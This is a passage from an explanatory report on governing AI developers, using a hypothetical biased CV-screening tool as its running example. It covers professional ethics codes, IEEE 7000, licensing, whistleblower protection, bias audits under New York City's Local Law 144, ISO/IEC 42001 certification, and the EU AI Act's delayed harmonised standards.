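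The study's comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the study tested whether the ACM code works better than a general appeal to ethics. Both might work better than nothing. Participants also reported only what they intended to do. A developer who needs the salary and has an impatient manager might behave worse than their answers suggest, while one who has discussed the code with colleagues for years might behave better.

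McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no effect. Nobody seems to have published a larger version of their experiment with AI developers. Such a study would be inexpensive and would settle more than revising a code's wording again.

One side finding was that none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the cheating software. Students who didn't mention the story were significantly more willing to write it. The researchers suggest that examples of real scandals may influence developers more than principles do. But students who follow the news may differ in other ways, and a student who recognises a famous scandal also knows which answer looks bad.

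### IEEE 7000 and the CV tool

A code leaves each engineer to work out what "avoid harm" means for a particular product. IEEE 7000-2021, a voluntary technical standard, describes how a team can do this together by turning the values of the people a system affects into requirements that engineers can build and test. The table shows the main stages of this process applied to the CV tool, with invented results.

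| Stage | What the vendor's team does | Result for career gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Explore the context | Describes how recruiters will use the tool and whom it will affect | The list includes people returning to work after caring for a relative |
| Find and rank values | Asks these people what they could gain or lose, and considers duties and effects on character as well as costs and benefits | Respect for care work ranks above speed |
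| Define ethical requirements | Writes down what each important value demands | A career gap alone must not lower an applicant's chances |
| Design against the risks | Turns the demand into features and tests | Adding a two-year gap to an otherwise identical CV may change the score by at most 1 point in 100, and the team checks 500 pairs before each release |
| Manage transparency | Keeps a record and shares the relevant parts, throughout the project | Employers can trace the test back to the people who asked for it |

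After this process, the engineer who found the problem with career gaps no longer has to argue from general principles, because the tool has failed a written requirement that managers approved. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff could measure problems but had little power to get them fixed, and this process might help with that.

IEEE 7000 gives each vendor a disciplined way to make its own measure but doesn't produce a common one. The standard doesn't set the limit of one point. A rival vendor could follow the same process and allow five, or interview only recruiters and never hear about career gaps. Even a one-point limit may be too loose. If scores are close together, one point could move an applicant from 95th place to 130th, and the recruiter reads only the first 100.

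IEEE 7000 is free to download, unlike ISO/IEC 42005. ISO and IEC have adopted it as an international standard, but this doesn't show that developers use it. The published evidence of its use is mainly case studies, several by people who helped to develop the method, such as Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business. These suggest that teams can carry out the process and that it identifies values they might otherwise overlook. Like the experiments on impact assessments, they don't show that the resulting products harm fewer people. IEEE's certification scheme for AI ethics is a separate programme.

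### What a licence adds

Expulsion from ACM, IEEE or BCS doesn't stop anyone from working in AI. BCS said, in remarks quoted by Business Biscuit, "we can't stop people from practising, because we don't regulate them."

A doctor in the United Kingdom, by contrast, needs a licence from the General Medical Council to practise. The law also reserves certain acts, such as prescribing many drugs, for doctors and a few other registered professions. A tribunal can strike a doctor off the register, after which continuing to practise as a doctor is an offence. Disciplinary panels also have detailed rules and decided cases, which Mittelstadt argues AI development lacks.

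Engineering is regulated more loosely. American states license professional engineers, who must sign and seal the plans for many buildings and public works, and state boards can revoke their licences. But most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so the people who design cars or phones usually aren't licensed. In the United Kingdom anyone can use the title "engineer", though "Chartered Engineer" is protected.

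The United States has already tried licensing software engineers. Texas began in 1998, and in 2013 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the licensing exams for all states, added a software engineering exam. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings. NCEES discontinued the exam after the April 2019 sitting because it had too few candidates.

Few people took the exam because most software developers work for companies covered by the exemption and had no need for a licence that required years of supervised experience. The profession was also divided. IEEE supported the exam, but ACM had decided in 1999 that software engineering was too immature for a licence to assure the public of anything. The exam's failure shows that few people will get an optional licence that employers don't ask for, but it is weak evidence about whether a compulsory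 one would protect the public.

### Proposals to license AI practitioners

BCS wants the British government to make Chartered status a licence to practise in key areas of computing, including AI. Practitioners would have to renew their registration regularly because the field changes quickly, and anyone "struck off" the register would lose their licence. BCS cites the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices on evidence from a faulty accounting system. Mittelstadt has also suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, and finds it odd that society licenses doctors and lawyers but not the people who build systems to replace their judgment.

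Supporters of a licence say it would give an engineer a reason to refuse. A manager who wants to release the CV tool with its career-gap problem can overrule an employee who quotes the ACM code, or find another who won't object. If the law required a registered person to sign the test report, anyone who signed a false report would risk losing their licence. Vendors would also face a little less competitive pressure, since their rivals would need signatures too.

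Critics object that AI is the work of teams. Forty people may have written parts of the CV tool, and none of them trained the foundation model inside it. The critics argue that punishing one engineer for the sales department's decision would be unjust, and that companies might hire a compliant signatory to take the blame. Bridge engineers also work in large teams, but their profession makes one licensed person responsible for checking the work and sealing the plans. That person can inspect the drawings and calculations, whereas the vendor's signatory couldn't inspect the foundation model and could honestly vouch only for tests of the finished tool.

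Employees can also put pressure on a company without holding a licence. In 2018 thousands of Google employees urged the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew its contract. But a protest at a little-known vendor over career gaps would attract much less attention.

A national licensing exam could also exclude people with no engineering degree, open-source contributors and developers abroad, who together produce much of AI. A 2015 White House review of occupational licensing found that it tends to raise prices and that most studies detected no improvement in quality. Canadian engineering regulators restrict the title "engineer". Technology companies complained that this made hiring harder, and in 2023 Alberta exempted software engineers from the rule.

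These drawbacks are a good argument against licensing everyone who trains a model. They apply much less to a rule that lets only licence holders do one thing, such as sign the test report for a hiring tool used on more than a certain number of people. The harder problem is that a disciplinary board would need to know what a competent report contains. Without an agreed test of how hiring tools treat career gaps, the board could punish a signatory who lied about the results but not one who chose a test that made the tool look good. This is why ACM's 1999 objection still has force, and why a licence would work better once a common measure exists than as a substitute for one.

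### Protection for employees who report dangers

Under all three codes, engineers are expected to speak up, and those who do can lose their jobs. In 1977 Virginia Edgerton lost her job after telling the head of a police dispatch system in New York City about a problem that degraded the service. IEEE supported her in its first such case, according to ETHW's *First-Hand:IEEE’s Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*. Engineers today shouldn't expect the same support. IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics* recounts that a proposed fund for members in conflict with their employers never started and that IEEE stopped all ethics support in 1998. A group of volunteer members has since asked IEEE to restore it, in IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*.

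The engineer therefore depends on the law, which varies by place and by the kind of danger.

| Place | What a protected report can concern | Would it cover the career-gap finding? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, dangers to health and safety, and some other wrongs, if reporting is in the public interest | Probably, if the engineer reasonably believes that the tool discriminates unlawfully |
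| European Union | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Only if it points to a breach of one of those laws |
| California, law on frontier AI | Catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and breaches of that law | No |
| California, general law | Suspected violations of any law | Probably, if the engineer has reasonable cause to think that the tool breaks discrimination law |

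California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to deal with the most serious safety risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A hiring tool that kept 5,000 carers out of work would fall far outside this definition.

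Most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI developers isn't illegal. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, made this point in an open letter in June 2024. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over safety, and to let staff raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect reports of substantial dangers from AI even if no law has been broken.

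An engineer's legal protection for reporting a hiring tool that penalises career gaps depends largely on the grounds of the report. No law in the United Kingdom forbids employers to reject people for having a career gap. But women take more time off to care for children, so penalising gaps may discriminate indirectly on grounds of sex, and an engineer who reports the tool on that basis has a much stronger claim to protection than one who simply calls it unfair. Before going to anyone outside the company, the engineer would be wise to see a lawyer, keep a dated record of the test results and check which regulator the law allows employees to approach. Even then, protection often means compensation from a tribunal after the dismissal, when the tool may already be screening applicants.

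## Independent audits and certification

An outside auditor can report a fault in the CV tool more easily than an employee can, because the auditor risks losing a client rather than a job. But an audit firm that depends on fees from the companies it examines still has a reason to be lenient with them.

### How an audit works

If the vendor of the CV tool hires an audit firm, the two first agree on criteria, such as that qualified applicants with a career gap must reach the shortlist at no less than 90% of the rate of other qualified applicants. The vendor and the firm also agree on which version of the tool, which vacancies and which months the audit will cover.

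The auditor then needs access. With an ordinary customer account, the auditor can submit invented CVs and compare the scores. With the vendor's logs, the auditor would also see what happened to real applicants, and might learn from the scoring instructions and staff interviews why the tool marks down a gap in a CV. Even a cooperative vendor can't give the auditor access to the internals of the foundation model, which belongs to another firm.

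During testing, the auditor compares this evidence with the criteria. The choice of who picks the sample matters, because a vendor that supplies 300 CVs can pick easy ones. The report should give the scope, the method, the results and how much confidence they deserve. The vendor then fixes what failed, and the auditor tests it again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop being true, which for an AI system can happen within days or weeks.

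### Auditing a company's process

An auditor can examine how the tool affects applicants or how the vendor runs its business, and many certificates cover only the latter.

| | Audit of the vendor's management | Audit of the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the vendor find and control risks in the way it says it does? | Does the tool reject qualified people because of a career gap? |
| Evidence | Policies, minutes, past assessments, interviews | Scores, code, applicants' results |
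| Possible finding | Nobody did an impact assessment before the March release | The tool rejects 30% of qualified applicants with a gap and 10% of the others |
| What it can miss | A harmful tool that came out of an orderly process | A careless process that will spoil the next release |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, and check regularly that these measures are working. A certifier reads the company's documents, then visits or interviews staff to see whether they follow the documented procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

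The certificate shows that an outside body found a working management system within a stated scope. Because the standard sets no limit on unfair results, a certified vendor's product can still be unfair. In principle, the CV tool's vendor could qualify after measuring the gap of 20 percentage points, recording it, and having a manager formally accept the risk.

Amazon's cloud division announced a certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Microsoft, Google and IBM hold certificates that cover some of their AI products. Buyers should check the scope, since a certificate for a company's office assistant does not cover its other models. A company with a certificate may also publish little. Reuel and colleagues found little detail on social effects in the reports of Google and Anthropic, which both hold certificates.

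In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that the market for this certification is new and that certifiers need specific competence criteria for their staff. The first certificates for Amazon and Anthropic predate these requirements. Anyone relying on a newer certificate can ask whether a national accreditation body, which checks certifiers, has assessed the certifier that issued it against ISO/IEC 42006.

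IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, comes closer to examining a product. Assessors trained by IEEE examine a particular system against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. They select the criteria that suit the system's use, which makes the assessment more relevant but means that two certified hiring tools may have met different requirements. No leading maker of foundation models seems to have publicised a CertifAIEd certificate for its models.

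### The CV tool in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates what a hiring tool does to applicants. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on an automated tool to hire or promote people in the city have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects and divides this by the share for the most successful group. In the earlier example, the CV tool shortlisted 52% of group A and 31% of group B:

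impact ratio for group B = 31% ÷ 52% = 0.60

Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Group B has 31 people on the shortlist and would need 42 to reach 0.8. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.60 and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

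The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not age, disability or career gaps. The tool could therefore reject every carer who applied without affecting the required figures, unless carers were concentrated in one of the measured groups.

The law treats tools that score applicants differently from tools that select them. For a scoring tool, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 1,000 As and 1,000 Bs apply, and 520 As and 480 Bs score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92, which looks fine. But the recruiter reads only the top 100 CVs, and 70 of those might come from As and 30 from Bs. At the cutoff the employer actually uses, the ratio would be 3% ÷ 7%, or 0.43.

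Averages across jobs can hide just as much disparity. Suppose a tool selects 40% of group A and 20% of group B for finance jobs, and 20% of group A and 40% of group B for warehouse jobs. With equal numbers of applicants everywhere, each group's overall selection rate is 30% and the ratio between them is 1, but within each kind of job the ratio is 0.5. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study that found roughly this pattern in 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor. When results were judged position by position, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one job where the tool's results for their group broke the four-fifths rule. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward if the tool had advanced these groups at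 the rate of the most favoured group.

The federal threshold may soon disappear. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines containing it conflict with Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, according to NT Lakis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, plans to rescind the guidelines. Its agenda projected a final decision in November and an effective date in January 2027, but the National Law Review reported that the EEOC had not issued a final rule. In their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of 14 states, including New York, maintain that federal agencies can't rewrite the underlying laws and that unjustified unequal effects remain illegal. If the guidelines are rescinded, an auditor could still calculate 0.60, but Americans would agree even less about what it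 means.

### What employers published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, much as a job applicant would, a few months after the law took effect. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audits and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

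The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring. Two employers could use the same CV tool and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required. Their sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere in the job market.

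Published audits may also be unusually favourable. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below this level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Withholding an audit can make financial sense. The city could fine an employer at most $1,500 a day for one continuing violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.60 could become evidence in a much more expensive lawsuit.

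For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and collected 116 audits from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the nine ratios in 386, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough for the audit to be counted. The 2025 collection was also larger and more recent.

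Sixteen percent of the audit reports used test data in place of records of real applicants, and in one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Employers may also pool their data with that of other firms using the same tool, so readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

Missing data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and the law leaves these people out of the ratios. To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have:

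s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Here *n* is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, *s* is how many of them the tool selected, and *x* is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The lower limit is the selection rate if all *x* applicants belong to the group and were rejected, and the upper limit is the rate if they all belong to it and were selected. For group B, the CV tool's *n* is 100 and *s* is 31. If another 40 applicants didn't state their group, B's true selection rate could be from 22% to 51%, and its impact ratio from 0.43 to 0.98.

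By this method, the true value of 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Under either assumption, an audit can't show much if the employer collects little data about its applicants.

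### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that in one case staff told the caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

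Complaints were a weak basis for enforcing this law. An applicant rejected by the CV tool has no way of knowing that an audit should exist, let alone that someone used random numbers in it. Wright and colleagues believed that the department could not investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that it could do so but rarely did.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to review audits more carefully and to ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, and it didn't commit to fully investigating the ones the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement. They work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and stands to gain business from stricter enforcement.

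The city has become more aggressive since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November client alert, says the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division for investigations that depend on data. It says the department's priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The added resources could fix the poor reviews and lost complaints, but an employer could still comply with the law by publishing an average that hides what happens in each job.

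### What makes an auditor independent

Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial interest in the employer or the result, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The table compares this arrangement with certification under ISO/IEC 42001 and with the audit of an American listed company's accounts.

| | Local Law 144 audit | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Audit of a listed company's accounts |
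|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Usually the employer or vendor | The company | The company |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Usually the employer or vendor | The company | Independent directors on the board's audit committee |
| Who checks the auditor? | Nobody accredits auditors | An accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | A public oversight board, which registers and inspects audit firms |
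| Who sees the result? | The public sees a summary | The public sees the certificate and the company keeps the report | The public sees the auditor's opinion |
| What does a bad auditor risk? | Mainly a dispute with the client | Loss of accreditation | Fines, a ban, lawsuits from investors |

Financial auditors also depend on fees from the companies they audit, so payment alone doesn't separate good arrangements from bad ones. But financial auditors also have an oversight board, the PCAOB, which inspects their work and can put a firm out of business. Congress created the board after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million in a year for the audit and $27 million for other services to Enron.

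Some of the best evidence on how to make audits more accurate comes from pollution audits. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired and paid their own auditors, who reported many plants as just within the legal limit when they were over it. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to a random group of plants, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

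The experiment changed all these things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It also relied on a legal limit and a physical measurement that a second person could repeat, both of which hiring tools lack. Still, New York could try a version of it by charging employers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and recalculating a sample of the ratios.

### Proposals for frontier developers

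Brundage and colleagues want the companies that build the most capable models to undergo something like a financial audit. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would see confidential material such as training records and the minutes of safety decisions. The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet technically possible, and the paper recommends the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Six American companies have promised to appoint auditors by 31 December, and those auditors could work at either of the two lowest levels.

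To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose a body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several contributors work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research that already test AI models or companies and would probably benefit from more demand for audits. This interest is no reason to dismiss the proposals, since most of them would make such organisations' own work harder.

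The risks in the proposal include some social effects, such as addiction and self-harm. A biased hiring score might count as a system error that harms a third party, but an auditor with limited time would probably look first at cyberattacks and stolen models.

Governments could also license the auditors. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025 that later stalled, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This protection would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but from the least demanding body, so the rigor of certification would have depended largely on how readily the state withdrew designations.

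Anthropic took a different approach in a bill it circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the bill as a whole weaker than the main one already before Congress.

Licensing auditors would let a regulator strike off those who do bad work. In New York, nobody could strike off an auditor who used random numbers. But few people know how to test advanced models, and many of them work for small non-profits or universities. An official who doesn't know what a good test looks like may license the firms with the best paperwork, and established auditors could use licensing to keep out new ones.

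A university team shouldn't need permission to publish a bias test, because readers can ignore a bad test or repeat it. But the people affected by a model can't ignore an auditor's signature that lets the developer release it or defend itself in court. A state that gives the signature this effect has good reason to control who signs.

### Auditing without an agreed measure

Without an agreed definition of "fair", even a licensed, independent auditor can certify only narrow statements about the CV tool. For example, the auditor could certify that the tool shortlisted 80% of each group in a sample of 600 qualified applicants for warehouse jobs in March. The auditor can also confirm that the vendor ran the tests it reported and followed its own policy.

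A company may then present such a statement as much broader than it is. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that wrote that an audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. They also found an auditor that passed tools when the data on most applicants' race or sex was missing, and they found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

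The history of accounting suggests that audits of AI developers can be required before there is an agreed measure of their systems' effects, though some people would rather wait. In 1933 and 1934, Congress began to require audited accounts from companies selling shares to the American public. The accounting profession didn't issue the first of its regular bulletins on how to prepare those accounts until 1939. Auditors had to decide hard cases before anyone had written the rules, and the rules could then draw on those decisions.

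New York City's law defines an impact ratio that compares each group with the most successful one, so it can't exceed 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The definition was incomplete, and this became clear only because the audits were published and could be compared. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

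For others to learn from the audits in this way, employers would have to publish them and the rule would have to change. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public repository, in a standard format with the tool's version number, and keep old audits available. The city could also require separate ratios for each kind of job, calculated at the cut-off the employer actually uses, with a range that allows for missing data.

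## What regulators require

New York City's law on hiring tools specifies one calculation and requires an outside auditor, but it covers few effects and sets no limit on the result. The European Union lists many effects and leaves the methods for measuring them to standards bodies and companies. American states mostly make companies publish their own methods. China has gone furthest in setting numerical limits, though mainly on what chatbots may say.

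### What the EU's AI Act asks of a hiring tool

The AI Act became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Software that filters job applications is on the high-risk list, so the CV tool's vendor (a "provider" in the Act) will have to meet those requirements if it sells to employers in the EU.

The vendor will have to examine its data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. It must also manage risks throughout the tool's life, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. These are goals, and the Act sets no limit on how many qualified applicants with a career gap a tool may reject.

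The Act's testing rules come closest to a method. Before selling the tool, the vendor must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The vendor chooses these metrics and thresholds before the final test. The technical file must explain why the metrics are appropriate and cover potentially discriminatory impacts.

In the earlier example, the CV tool picked 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people in each group. It would pass a test of equal error rates with a tolerance of five percentage points, but fail a test that requires a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8, because its ratio is 0.60. Under the Act, a vendor could use either test if it justified the choice. Fixing the metric in advance stops a vendor from running both tests and reporting only the one it passed, but a vendor that has sold the tool for three years already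 knows which test the tool would pass.

| Part of a common measure | What the Act supplies for hiring tools | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| List of effects | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, including illegal discrimination | Which groups and effects to test for in a given product |
| Method | A duty to test with metrics chosen in advance | The metric and the test data |
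| Threshold | A duty to set one, and to judge the remaining risk "acceptable" | The number |
| Independent checker | Authorities that can inspect after the sale | The check before the sale, which the vendor does itself |

### Late standards and later deadlines

Harmonised standards were supposed to supply much of what the Act leaves out. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting them at the Commission's request. A vendor that follows a standard is presumed to comply only once the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal.

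The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. When it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They had told Euronews (2025) in April that the work would run into 2026 so that it could reflect the state of the art and win consensus.

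In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
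| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most other rules outside the high-risk ones |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including hiring (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (previously 2 August 2027) |

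The Commission had first proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards or other support was available, and no later than the two new dates. Parliament and the member states made those dates fixed start dates instead, so the rules will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

The case for postponing is that, without standards, a small vendor would have to guess what "appropriate" means and pay lawyers for advice. The case against is that the Act never made its duties depend on standards, and a vendor can find out whether its tool rejects carers without one. Companies whose staff sit on the drafting committee also gain time when the committee is slow, whatever the reason.

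The exemption for older products may matter more than the 16 months. If the vendor puts a version of the CV tool on the EU market in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to new customers without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but systems for private employers have no such deadline. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and avoid significant changes. Few could avoid them for long, because replacing the tool's foundation model would probably count as one, although a vendor might dispute that.

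Some of the July changes should make testing easier. Privacy law restricts the use of data on race, religion and health, and a lack of such data spoiled many of New York's audits. Vendors and employers in the EU may now use it, under strict safeguards, where they can't detect or correct bias without it, though employers don't have to. The Act also requires the vendor and the maker of its foundation model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine, which should help with the problem of three firms each holding part of the evidence.

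### The first standard and the draft on bias

Only one harmonised standard for the Act has reached the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The standard sets requirements for a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

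EN 18286 therefore concerns how the vendor runs its business, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does, and following it creates no presumption that the CV tool is fair. But the Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this part of the Act because its aim and its definition of "risk" differ fundamentally from the Act's. The AI Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, while ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about the company's own goals. A company therefore gets no presumption of compliance from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

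The standard that matters most for the CV tool, prEN 18283 on managing bias, is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists a version dated November 2026. It covers "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias in the data, the model and the system. The scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

That wording suggests that the standard will govern how organizations choose a metric without specifying which one. A vendor that specifies equal error rates and an employer that specifies equal selection rates would both be managing the bias they don't want. The phrase doesn't oblige either of them to count career gaps. Two vendors could therefore follow the same standard and publish figures that nobody can compare, although each would have to record which metric it chose.

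The draft may also arrive late. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public draft in October 2025 to citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the bias standard would be cited around November 2027, a few weeks before hiring tools have to comply.

### Who checks the vendor

For most listed high-risk uses, the developer assesses its own compliance. It checks its quality system and technical file, signs a declaration that the tool complies, and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor. Legislators chose self-assessment for the Act partly because few outside bodies knew how to assess AI, and the shortage of qualified auditors suggests that this concern was justified. But an employer that sees the CE mark on a hiring tool may well assume that an independent body has tested it.

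After a product is sold, national authorities can demand documents, order corrections and take it off the market. Bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain the vendor's documentation through these authorities, so someone who can recognize indirect discrimination could see the test results. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A small vendor with sales of €10 million would therefore risk at most €300,000.

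Outsiders will also see more, because the vendor must register the tool in an EU database, along with its instructions for use. Those instructions must give the tool's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people. A small vendor that no transparency index has covered would then have a public entry. The entry's usefulness will depend heavily on how vendors interpret "when appropriate".

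Employers that use the tool will have to tell applicants about it, and a rejected applicant will be able to ask what part it played in the decision. If the employer is a city council, it will also have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights under Article 27. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a common form that deployers covered by Article 27 will have to use. A shared form will make their answers easier to compare, but it can't ensure that they answer honestly.

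### Private bodies and public rights

Critics object that private organisations are settling questions about people's rights. In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory took this complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. It argued that EU courts treat harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the people who draft them are in effect making law. Yet the public can't see the drafting committee's minutes or find out whom its members work for. The group also said that a few large companies dominate the work.

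In its reply of February 2026, the Commission said that seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers and that it reviews each finished standard before citing it. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public consultation, and member states or the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited. The Commission also said that the work needs engineers and that companies will be the main users of the standards. Groups representing consumers, trade unions and small firms take part with EU funding, and a survey within the committee found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

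The last point is weaker than it sounds, because the Commission says it has no official statistics on who takes part, and the committee's membership list leaves out professional affiliations. An "independent" expert could be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients. Funding is also uneven. The consumer group receives about €1.37 million a year from the EU for all its work on standards, which covers many subjects besides AI.

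The Commission says it may check that a standard fits the law but may not interfere with the technical content. This is a problem because some choices that look technical are decisions about values, such as whether a hiring tool should have equal error rates or equal selection rates. The committee could leave that decision to each vendor, as the scope of the bias draft suggests it might. That would answer the criticism that a private committee is deciding questions of rights, but private companies would decide them instead and record their reasoning in a technical file.

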